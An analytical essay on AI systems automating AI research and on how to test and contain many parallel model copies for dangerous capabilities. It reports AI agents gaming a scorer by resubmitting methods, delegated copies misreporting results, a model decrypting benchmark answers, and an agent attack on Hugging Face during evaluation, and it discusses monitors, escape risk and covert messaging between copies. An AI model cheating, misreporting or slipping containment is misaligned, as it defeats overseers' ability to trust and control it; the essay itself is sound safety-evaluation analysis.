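In September, Anthropic began publishing an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale behind it, which Epoch AI developed. It runs from AL0, where people do everything, to AL5, where AI works without people. Three of the levels matter here:

- At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction.
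- At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- At AL5, AI finds a problem, decides what to do about it, builds and tests a solution, and puts it into use.

Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. If a researcher tells Claude to find out why a training run has slowed and then approves the fix, Claude counts as leading that task, even though the researcher noticed the slowdown and decided it mattered.

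Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages and notes that it used its own models to make the ratings, so Claude was rating Claude. A consistently overgenerous rater could inflate the 26%, but that alone probably wouldn't produce a rise from almost nothing in six months.

The index measures who does the work, and a company can hand over a quarter of its work without getting much faster. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, people at Anthropic now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it, which the company calls a textbook example of Amdahl's law. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks AI has made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Its later assessment of Opus 5.5 also found no sustained doubling. Some of Anthropic's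 evidence on this comes from staff surveys, for which METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* recommended larger samples, different framing and finer answer options.

The 30,000 agents made over a billion decisions in August, or roughly one per agent every 80 seconds. An automated monitor checked each action before the agent carried it out and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 20,000 in the month. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of them. We don't know how many of the agents exchanged results, so we can infer little from their number about how much they worked together.

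OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announces that the company has an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher used over $600 of model time a day at OpenAI's public prices.

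Over the previous six months, people still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote.

### Five agents and a leaderboard

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested agents on research whose results could be clearly scored. They chose ten known faults of AI models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to retrain a small model to reduce the fault.

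Four other agents first wrote a survey of earlier methods. Each of the five then worked in rounds. In each round, it read the survey and the leaderboard, proposed a method, and trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor (GPU). A separate program scored the result. The agents posted their results and code to a shared forum, so any of them could extend another's method. Each round was a new session, with a file of notes to carry over what the agent had learned.

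On each benchmark, the score is the share of the remaining gap that the method closes:

closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

If a model told the truth 40% of the time before training and 70% afterwards, the method closed half the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of their results on three to five benchmarks, which is the nth root of the product of n results. A method that closes 50% of the gap on each of three benchmarks scores 50%. One that closes 90%, 60% and 0% has the same ordinary average but scores zero, so agents couldn't do well by neglecting a benchmark. The evaluator also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

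Scores rose for all ten faults. Models trained with the top method for each fault also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the model's score on an automated audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise that same score, so the result may overstate how well it did.

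For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the researchers' best on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Running five agents for that long cost about $130 in model fees, while each researcher earned $150 an hour for up to eight hours.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers couldn't revise an idea after seeing how it scored. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check for damage. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 scored methods, so some of it is luck. If 150 equally good methods had random scoring errors with a standard deviation of three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high. A fair comparison would give the human researchers the same GPU, leaderboard and number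 of tries as the agents.

To find out what sharing added, the study repeated the sycophancy task without the forum. Five agents that couldn't read each other's results closed 17.1% of the gap, nearly three quarters of the 23.3% closed by five that could. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference could be chance. The agents had similar ideas anyway, with 98% of their methods for sycophancy retraining the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

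A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Repeated attempts help when the scorer is reliable, but these exploited its noise. A larger group gets more chances to do this, so a scorer that is accurate enough for five agents may be too noisy for 5,000.

### Two papers that their reviewers rejected

Most research questions don't come with a score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One was about the "personas" that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given unfamiliar data.

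For each question, an agent based on Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 for model fees and a separate budget for GPUs. It could delegate work to other copies. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken GPU set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. People fixed a bug in the harness, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft, but otherwise left the agents alone. Copies doing delegated work misreported results five times, and the orchestrator caught all five.

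The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent working on tables had tried a few ways to detect unusual data and, when they failed, concluded that nothing inside the model could help, which its reviewer called "a huge leap".

Kirgis and colleagues attribute the failures to poor judgement about what makes research publishable, uncreative responses to problems, reluctance to abandon a failing approach, poor use of time and money, and drift from instructions. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

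The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. One reviewing copy rejected every draft it saw. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but they needed to rethink the research.

To check whether the harness was to blame, the study repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in a mode that coordinates several agents. The group found a more realistic dataset than the one the first agent had mainly used, but it made most of the same mistakes. The main effect of working in parallel was that money ran out instead of time. The group spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with almost 100 hours left.

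Two questions are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approaches. Some of the study's researchers are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which they disclose as a possible bias. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models than the ones tested.

### Why one model got such different results

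Apart from the extra trials, both studies used Opus 4.8, so a difference in models can't explain the results. The most likely explanation is that the agents in Chen and colleagues' experiments could check their progress more easily. After half an hour of training, they could see from the leaderboard that an idea was bad. An agent with an open question has to decide for itself whether a failed experiment means that the idea was wrong or the experiment was too small. Kirgis and colleagues found that their agents repeatedly discarded reasonable ideas after small tests.

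Extra copies don't remove this difficulty. A hundred copies could write a hundred papers, but if an expert needs a day to review each, finding the best would take one expert 100 days. AI reviewers might be faster, but Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether their AI reviewers could recognise a good paper, because neither paper deserved acceptance. One outside AI tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents relied too much on that recommendation.

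Another difference between the studies is that Chen and colleagues' agents could succeed by adapting published techniques, while a NeurIPS paper has to offer something new. A cleaner test would give agents the same research question twice, once with a score to improve and once without.

Unnoticed mistakes may be worse than visible failures. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research is hard to supervise, so agents could produce convincing work with serious errors. The developer would then trust the next model when it shouldn't. More copies wouldn't necessarily catch these errors, since copies tend to miss the same ones.

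### When experiments need scarce computing power

Testing each method in the study by Chen and colleagues took one GPU half an hour. If 30,000 agents each ran one such test after another, they would need 30,000 GPUs. Experiments on large models need far more computing power. A company can therefore run out of chips for experiments while it still has many ideas to test.

A production function is a formula for how much output a set of inputs gives. Let L be research labour, from people and agents together, and let E be the computing power for experiments. Set both to 1 for today's amounts. A simple formula for research output R is

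R = (½ × L^θ + ½ × E^θ)^(1/θ)

where θ (theta) describes how well one input can replace the other. The equal weights of ½ keep the arithmetic easy.

Suppose labour and compute are substitutes, so that agents can make up for missing chips by choosing experiments more carefully or testing ideas on smaller models. If θ = ½, then 100 times the labour with the same compute gives R = (½ × 10 + ½ × 1)², or about 30.

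If they are instead complements, with θ = −1, agents can think of more ideas, but each idea still needs its own large experiment. The same increase in labour gives R = 1 / (½ × 1/100 + ½ × 1), or 1.98, and adding more agents can't take R above 2.

| Labour | Compute | Output if substitutes | Output if complements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | 1 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 1 | 30 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 266 | 1.998 |
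| 100 | 10 | 43 | 18 |

The top row uses OpenAI's 3.1 agent-days per human day and generously assumes that an agent gets as much done in an hour as a researcher. In the bottom row, ten times the compute raises output ninefold if the inputs are complements, but by less than 50% if they are substitutes.

With compute fixed, the formula for complements becomes Amdahl's law, with scarce compute in place of serial work. If the threefold speed-up that Noam Brown doesn't rule out were the maximum, compute's weight in this formula would be one third instead of one half. The hundredfold speed-up that he doesn't expect soon would require a weight below 1%.

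Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure it, but their study was inconclusive, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's figures suggest that chips are scarce. In August, new security rules cut the GPUs used for one kind of training on its Astra models by 59% in a week, and about 85% of the freed capacity went to other models. Researchers evidently had other experiments ready to run, although they also had more time for them once the Astra work slowed.

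A chip that is running an agent can't run an experiment at the same time, so beyond some point adding more agents slows research down. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute used to run coding models grew 100-fold in six months.

Alignment research faces the same limit. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that safety got about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research in a sample week in July, and 12% of the part used by AI-run research. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because, when work helped safety and capability equally, it counted that work as capability. Chen and colleagues warn that the harder faults may appear only when a model works for days, so each test would take much longer than 30 minutes. Alignment could then progress more slowly than capability, even with as many agents working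 on it.

### Can the loop sustain itself?

Better models help to find better algorithms, which lead to still better models. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would make AI progress keep speeding up without any growth in staff or computing power. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Their rough calculation goes as follows:

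1. Research inputs have roughly tripled each year, and so has the efficiency of algorithms. They infer that 1% more research effort eventually gives 1% more efficiency.
2. An efficiency gain of 1% raises a model's score on the index by about 0.065 points.
3. For the loop to sustain itself, each point must therefore raise research effort by at least 1% / 0.065, or about 15%.

The recent figure is probably lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to programmers was still unclear. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, which is a gain of 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). Reaching the threshold over those 16 points would have taken roughly a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is too high, and conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently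 strong enough". If Anthropic is right that its research isn't yet twice as fast, the figure is at most about 4% per point.

The threshold is uncertain as well. The paper also cites an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. At that rate, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the 9% from the staff survey would exceed it. But research inputs may have grown more than threefold a year since companies began running so many agents. If they grew ninefold a year while efficiency tripled, the threshold would double to about 31%. So the conclusion is safe only if the staff survey greatly overstated the gain or the recent growth in inputs was large, both of which are plausible.

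In another part of the model, an extra point on the index is worth about as much as 16% to 35% more copies of the old AI model. If the company divides its money efficiently, the effect on total research effort depends on the share of the research budget spent on running agents. At the upper estimate, the loop would sustain itself only if agents took about half the budget, while at the lower estimate even the whole budget wouldn't be quite enough. No public data show what that share is.

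### What each side can reply

People who expect an acceleration can object that an average over 16 points hides a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, the gain per point would be 19%, above the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the effect is probably growing. They cite an Anthropic test of decisions about AI research, in which Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

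The rejected papers may not matter much for this argument either. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that automating AI development may not require open-ended research, because agents might make enough progress by working on problems whose results can be scored, such as making training cheaper. Cheaper training would also ease the shortage of chips. The 15% calculation leaves out the extra chips companies could buy if better models earned more money.

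Sceptics can reply that problems with measurable scores are the ones where agents are most likely to run out of improvements to make. If software already uses a GPU at 50% of its possible speed, agents can at most double that speed, however many there are. Cunningham and colleagues describe how this could produce a "growth spurt", in which agents rapidly improve the parts of AI development they are good at, and progress then slows to the pace of the other parts. Algorithms may also need ever larger training runs to show their full benefit, which extra researchers can't supply.

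Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could test how much chips limit research by giving teams random amounts of labour and compute. As a cheaper alternative, managers could estimate how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. But in the formula above, doubling labour alone raises output by 46% if the inputs are substitutes and by 33% if they are complements, and managers could hardly judge so small a difference. With ten times the labour, output would be 4.3 times as high for substitutes and 1.8 times as high for complements, so managers would do better to estimate the effect of a tenfold increase.

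## How to test many copies at once

After the Hugging Face attack and the Navier–Stokes proof, nobody gave a single copy the whole group's budget, so we don't know how much working as a group helped. Testers could compare a group with a single copy on the same total budget before a model's release, but they usually test one copy at a time.

### What present tests assume

The best-known measure of what an agent can do alone is its time horizon, which METR tracks in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the agent is expected to complete with a given reliability, such as half the time. METR calculates it from over a hundred software tasks. METR intends each task to be a coherent piece of work that people couldn't easily divide, so 1,000 one-hour maths problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task. That makes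 sense for measuring one agent, but it leaves out easily divided work, where extra copies help most.

METR also limits how much an agent may write. In METR's *Measuring Time Horizon Using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), the limit was originally eight million tokens for Claude Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5 in every harness, although some harnesses may need more than others. One task also limited how many times the agent could query a function. In several runs, Opus 4.5 used most of its queries in an automated script that failed to print the results. The test used only one copy, but a second copy with its own queries could have avoided this mistake if the first had warned it.

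The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests AI models on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. The best known, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack, which one agent attempts with up to 100 million tokens. AISI told Anthropic that Claude Opus 5 completed the attack in 8 of 10 attempts. A harder range, Doing Life, adds basic protection such as anti-virus software, but no defenders respond to the attack. It therefore doesn't penalize an agent for being slow, and wouldn't penalize a large group for being easy to detect.

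Developers' own tests for dangerous abilities also consist of separate attempts. The table compares The Last Ones with two tests in the system card for Opus 5 (July 2026):

| Test | Task | Limit per attempt | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Attack a simulated company network | 100 million tokens | 10 |
| ExploitBench | Exploit known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 300 turns, 12 hours | 5 per flaw |
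| Firefox 147 | Turn a known crash into a working attack | Not given | 5 per type of crash |

With five attempts per task, the lowest nonzero success rate a tester can measure on a single task is 20%. An average success rate below that across many tasks can still matter for a group of copies. In the Firefox test, the older Opus 4.8 produced a full working attack in 22 of 250 attempts, or 8.8%. If 30 copies each started from a randomly chosen type of crash, at least one would succeed about 94% of the time.

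In February 2026, Anthropic tested several training snapshots of Opus 4.6 and, to be cautious, used the best score that any of them achieved. But for AI research, the model had roughly reached the scores below which Anthropic could easily rule out a dangerous level of ability, so Anthropic relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey. None of the 16 people surveyed thought the model could fully automate an entry-level researcher's job, even with the harnesses they expected soon. Those harnesses could include teams of copies, but the survey is weak evidence about teams that nobody has run.

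### BrowseComp with teams

Anthropic does publish team results for harmless benchmarks. The longest series is for BrowseComp, the web-research benchmark. The scores below come from Anthropic's revised system card for Opus 4.6, a compilation by R&D World for Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, and the system card for Opus 5:

| Model | One agent | Team | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.7% | 86.6% | 17% |
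| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | 88.5% | 27% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 93.3% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.5% | 93.6% | 33% |

Teams scored higher than single agents with every model, but we can't tell from the table whether newer models cooperate better, because the harness changed from one model to the next. Anthropic got the 88.5% for Opus 4.8 with an orchestrator that had no search tools and waited for its helpers to finish. The 93.3% for Mythos 5 came from a team whose helpers worked in the background, according to Natural 20's *Mythos 5 Just Got Released*. The best Opus 5 team had ten agents that sent each other messages.

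The speed figures for Opus 5 come from a comparison that changed both the number of agents and the length of each agent's run. A team of five was 5.6 times as fast as one agent limited to ten million tokens, and a team of ten was 5.9 times as fast. Five agents sharing the same work can't normally be more than five times as fast as one, but each team member was limited to one million tokens, so it had to stop much sooner than the single agent.

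A team may also be better at finding ways to cheat. *Claude Opus 4.6 Breaks BrowseComp Benchmark by Deductive Reasoning* (2026) describes a case reported by Anthropic in which the model worked out that it was taking a benchmark and decrypted the hidden answers. Anthropic's revised card lists such unintended solutions on 11 of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions with several agents (0.87%) and 3 with one (0.24%). A gap that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. When Anthropic removed the leaked answers and reran the team's 11 questions, the team still got eight right. The effect on the score was small, but a tester who doesn't look for such cases could credit cooperation for answers the team got by cheating.

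### How scores depend on the budget

A team of copies uses more compute than one copy, so testers need to know what the extra compute does without a team. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI tested this in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They gave six models much larger compute budgets than usual on five benchmarks and let them submit answers repeatedly. When a model's context filled up, the model continued from a summary of its earlier work.

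They also asked whether it is better to spend a fixed number of tokens on one long run or on ten independent runs, each a tenth as long. The ten runs count as a success if any of them succeeds.

| Benchmark | Usual limit | New limit | Gain in points | One long run | Ten short runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
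| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software bugs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

Each short run needs enough tokens to make progress. Ten short runs beat one long run on Humanity's Last Exam once the total reached about 219,000 tokens, but on SWE-Bench Pro the total had to be at least 23 million. Newer models also gained less from splitting the tokens among ten runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one, but the study used only 12 FrontierMath problems, so one problem could change that result.

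Even large token budgets may be too small for hacking tests. McFadyen and colleagues consider a model to have stopped improving if a tenfold increase in tokens would add less than one percentage point to its score. By that measure, all ten models they examined on 71 capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, and three of five were still improving at 100 million on The Last Ones. An agent that fails at either limit may therefore simply have run out of tokens.

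McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores as a curve over a wide range of budgets. They didn't compare long and short runs on the hacking tasks, and none of their copies could communicate. So their study doesn't show whether 30 copies would be better at hacking than one copy with 30 times the budget.

### Five conditions

A tester could answer that question by running the same model on the same tasks in five ways. The table uses a group of 30 copies, and the scores are invented.

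| Condition | Score | Compare with | The difference isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. One copy with the usual budget | 10% | | |
| B. One copy with the whole team's budget | 18% | A | Extra compute |
| C. 30 independent copies and a checker | 25% | A | Repeated attempts |
| D. 30 copies that can communicate | 31% | C | Cooperation |
| E. 30 communicating copies with the best available harness | 40% | D | Orchestration |

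In this example, single-copy tests at the usual budget would miss three quarters of what the group can do. Of the missing 30 points, 15 come from repeated attempts, 6 from cooperation and 9 from orchestration. A tester who can't afford to run a team would still find half of the gap by running condition C. Comparing D with B also shows whether a team can do something that one copy can't do with the same total budget.

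The differences mean what the table says only if the tester is careful about several details.

- Conditions B to E must have the same total number of tokens, including those spent on messages and by an orchestrator.
- The groups in C, D and E should each submit one answer, which the same checker chooses. Otherwise 30 independent copies have an advantage because they can submit 30 answers. The tester should also report whether any copy found a right answer, because an attacker can often try them all.
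- The copy in B should work in sessions and keep notes, so that a risky trial ends only one session.
- Single copies should get the same tools and advice as the team where these apply to them because, as Samway and colleagues found, guidance alone can close much of the gap.

The number of copies, the time and the number of tokens need separate tests. If each of N copies writes r tokens an hour for T hours, then

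total tokens = N × r × T

so adding copies for the same length of time also adds tokens. An attacker with plenty of money resembles a test that adds copies and gives each the full budget. To find out whether a team is efficient, the tester should instead hold the total fixed while adding copies. To learn whether speed matters, the tester can keep the number of copies and tokens the same and shorten the deadline.

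A tester who records when each run succeeds can use one set of long runs to find the success rate at the full time limit and at every shorter one. Agents that know about a deadline may pace themselves differently, so the tester should repeat a few runs with the shorter limits actually imposed.

### From 30 copies to 1,000

Few testers can afford to run 1,000 copies many times, so they will have to extrapolate. Suppose a tester has 100 dangerous tasks and runs condition C with 1, 3, 10 and 30 copies. The groups solve 10%, 15%, 20% and 25% of the tasks (these numbers are invented too). A simple formula fits them almost perfectly:

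score = 10 + 10 × log₁₀(N)

Each tenfold increase in copies adds ten points, so 1,000 copies should solve 40% of the tasks.

But the same scores could come from copies that fail alike. Suppose every copy can do 7 of the tasks, each copy has a 30% chance on another 9, and each has a 4% chance on 12 more. The other 72 tasks need something that no copy can work out. The table compares the two explanations:

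| Copies | Measured | Formula | Copies that fail alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 15% | 15% | 14% |
| 10 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 | 25% | 25% | 24% |
| 100 | | 30% | 28% |
| 300 | | 35% | 28% |
| 1,000 | | 40% | 28% |

With up to 30 copies, the explanations' predictions never differ by more than one task. The difference is still small at 100 copies, but at 300 it is large enough to tell the explanations apart. Since the copies don't communicate, the tester can run them one after another and record the results for each task. If the last 200 of the 300 attempts solve no task that the first 100 missed, the formula is probably wrong.

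Here the formula exaggerates the danger, but extrapolation can also hide it. Take the earlier five-step task, where nine of the ten methods at each step end a copy's run. A team that tries one method at a time and shares the results finishes with these probabilities:

| Copies in the team | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% |
| 3 | 0.02% |
| 10 | 2% |
| 30 | 86% |
| 46 or more | 100% |

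A tester who stopped at ten copies would probably see only failures and conclude that extra copies don't help, because a team shows no improvement until it has enough members to survive its own trials.

The model's ability can have a similar threshold. Suppose a task requires copies to hand work to each other 20 times, and one bad handover ruins the result. If each handover works 80% of the time, the team succeeds about 1% of the time. The team's success rate rises to 12% if handovers work 90% of the time, 36% at 95%, and 82% at 99%. A slightly better model could therefore make a useless team dangerous. Testers would see little sign of this in the older model's scores on the whole task, so they should also measure how often single handovers work.

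### What would support a claim of inability

Suppose a developer wants to claim that 1,000 copies with the best known harness would complete a certain attack less than 5% of the time. Testing this directly at 95% confidence would take 59 runs with no successes, or 59,000 copies in all. A smaller test can support the claim only if the copies fail by a wide margin.

Clymer and colleagues suggest creating a margin by making the task easier, which also works for teams. The tester could give 30 copies the passwords they need, or start them after step 20 of a 32-step attack. If the copies still always fail at the same step, and a hint about that step doesn't help, the model probably lacks something that more copies won't supply. The score for partial progress should also have stopped rising in every condition. If it rises by at most one point for each tenfold increase in copies, going from 30 to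 1,000 should add at most about 1.5 points. That projection assumes no threshold between 30 and 1,000 copies, so it can't replace testing on easier versions of the task.

AISI's results include both kinds of failure. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving well before the end, however many tokens it had, and McFadyen and colleagues think it had reached the limit of its ability. Opus 5 has never completed Doing Life, but its best attempt reached step 22 of 23. The second case leaves no margin, so a developer shouldn't use it to argue that a group of copies would fail.

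The number of attempts matters too. Opus 5 also failed to complete an industrial control range called Cooling Tower, which the earlier Mythos Preview had completed in 3 of 10 attempts. If Opus 5 had ten attempts, its true chance of success could still be as high as 26%.

Even a well-supported claim that a model can't do something may not hold for the next model. Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview could complete The Last Ones. Results about teamwork may go out of date especially quickly. On ProgramBench, Opus 4.8 teams finished level with single agents, but with Opus 5, a lead agent with helpers scored highest.

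So the developer should rerun conditions D and E for each new model, even if the single-copy score has barely changed. The claim about the old model may also become outdated, because someone may publish a better harness than the one used in condition E, or the model may become cheaper to run. If the price falls by 90%, an attacker can afford ten times as many copies.

### Cost, tasks and harnesses

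A large developer can afford to run this design for its most serious risks, though an outside tester might not be able to. With 100 million tokens per copy, as in The Last Ones, each of conditions B to E uses three billion tokens for a group of 30. Ten repetitions of the whole design would use about 121 billion, slightly less than OpenAI's agents wrote on the Navier–Stokes problem.

To save money, the tester can use the same 300 single attempts for condition A and, by drawing groups of 3, 10 or 30 from them, for condition C. The tester can also stop as soon as any condition produces a success, because that disproves the claim that the group can't do the task. Only models that fail in A, B and C need the more expensive tests in D and E.

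Finding out why a group succeeds takes more runs. A tester needs about 62 runs of each condition on a single task to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 30% and 10%. With ten runs of each, the tester would often miss a large benefit from cooperation.

Testing is also difficult because few tasks are long enough to keep a large group busy. The Last Ones is a single task, and repeating it doesn't measure performance on other networks. Harmless tasks with the same structure could help, such as finding one planted flaw among thousands of programs. Scoring partial progress also yields more information from each long task, but an average can mislead, because the best attempt matters more to an attacker who can run many copies. On Doing Life, Opus 5 completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5, but its best attempt went one step further.

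A tester's harness may also be worse than an attacker's. On BrowseComp, the orchestrator's team for Opus 4.8 beat the team of five by about three points, so testing only the team of five would have understated what a group can do. Testers should try several harnesses. But, as *The Capability Frontier* points out, the best score from several noisy runs overstates what a model can do. Testers can fix this by using half of the tasks to choose the harness and reporting its score on the other half.

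### Containing the test

Testing a group for dangerous abilities can be dangerous, as the July attack on Hugging Face showed. OpenAI and Anthropic both switch off their usual safeguards when they test for hacking ability.

The risk that at least one copy finds a way out of its workspace grows with the number of copies. Suppose each copy has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding one. The chance that at least one copy gets out is 0.1% in 100 single attempts and 39% in 50 runs of 1,000 copies. These figures assume that the copies don't help each other, but in conditions D and E, a copy that finds a way out can tell all the others.

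Testers therefore have to contain the whole group. The test network should have no connection to the internet, and tasks that need web research can use stored web pages, as OpenAI's mathematics agents did. Testers should also look for services that copies could use to leave messages, such as the shared download service in the July attack. Besides being a safety risk, secret communication in condition C would make cooperation look less useful than it is.

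The testers need a way to stop every copy at once, and they should try it before the test begins. They should start with three copies and read the logs before moving to ten and then 30. People can't read every message from 1,000 agents in time, so the testers also need automatic monitoring of the group as a whole, such as an alarm that goes off when many copies suddenly contact the same machine. If the testers can't contain 1,000 copies, they should stay with a smaller group and make a weaker claim.

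## What safety frameworks and safety cases say about the number of copies

Testing a group of copies costs far more than testing one, so developers may do it only where a rule requires it. Some of these rules are in developers' own safety frameworks, which say which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do once a model has them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such policies. Three of the most important are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

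Governments have also written rules. Companies can sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's Safety and Security chapter covers the most capable models. California's 2025 law SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

None of these five texts sets a number of copies that a developer must test:

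| Text | What it assesses | Copies and parallel budgets | Harnesses | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | The model and, for AI research, the company's rate of progress | No mention | No mention | Covered |
| OpenAI, version 2 | The model and some agent systems | No mention | Best available | Covered for important agents |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | "Models or systems" | No mention | Covered | Covered for large-scale use in AI research |
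| EU Code of Practice | The model and the conditions of its use | Parallel running counts as a source of risk, but no number | Must match what attackers could build | Covered |
| SB 53 | The model | No mention | No mention | Covered |

### Where scale enters the rules

Anthropic assesses models, but the scale of use affects which ones it must report on. Its Risk Reports, due every three to six months, must cover any internal model it deploys for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". The policy doesn't define "large-scale". Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working on one platform in August 2026, but people still supervised them, so it's unclear whether that use would count.

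The threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's policy concerns what a well-resourced team could do with the model, and the example is a programme with millions of dollars. By one outside estimate, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run with 10,000 agents would have cost a customer about that much. Such a team could therefore run thousands of copies, but the policy doesn't require a test with a comparable budget.

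OpenAI commits to testing models with the best available harnesses to approximate what an attacker could get out of them. A team of copies is a kind of harness, so a strict reading would require testing a team wherever teams do better. But a tester could also comply by giving one copy excellent tools. OpenAI must repeat its assessment when a significant change in deployment makes the old one inapplicable. Its examples include releasing the weights and letting customers retrain the model, but not a large increase in the number of copies.

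OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting this framework, after the Hugging Face attack in July and early tests of its Astra model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes work on monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. Tests before release would have come too late to prevent the attack, because the agents carried it out during an internal evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that many projects involving Astra or hacking remained paused until they could meet a tougher security standard.

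Google DeepMind refers to "models or systems" when it defines its critical capability levels, the points at which severe harm becomes more likely without safeguards. But it sets each level by finding the smallest set of capabilities that a model would need to cause the harm. The framework therefore doesn't settle how to classify an ability that a group of copies has but a single copy lacks. Version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, adds lower levels that the company will track as early warnings. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, considers this an improvement but criticises the company's continued reliance on its own judgement.

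The EU Code comes closest to addressing groups. It lists the ability to run a model in parallel, access to other AI systems, and interactions between them as things that can make a model riskier. Companies that sign must try as hard as relevant attackers would to get the most out of the model. Their testers must also have enough computing power for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, though "parallel" here may only mean running several tests at once.

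SB 53 requires large developers to assess the risk of catastrophe from using their models internally, where they often run the most copies. Whether the law covers a model depends on how much computation was used to train it, regardless of how many copies run.

### Thresholds that already measure every copy

Rules about AI research are different, because several of them measure what all of a company's copies achieve together. Anthropic considers its threshold for automated research met in either of two cases:

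- Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five.
- AI progress becomes at least twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. Automation must also plausibly be a large part of the reason, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

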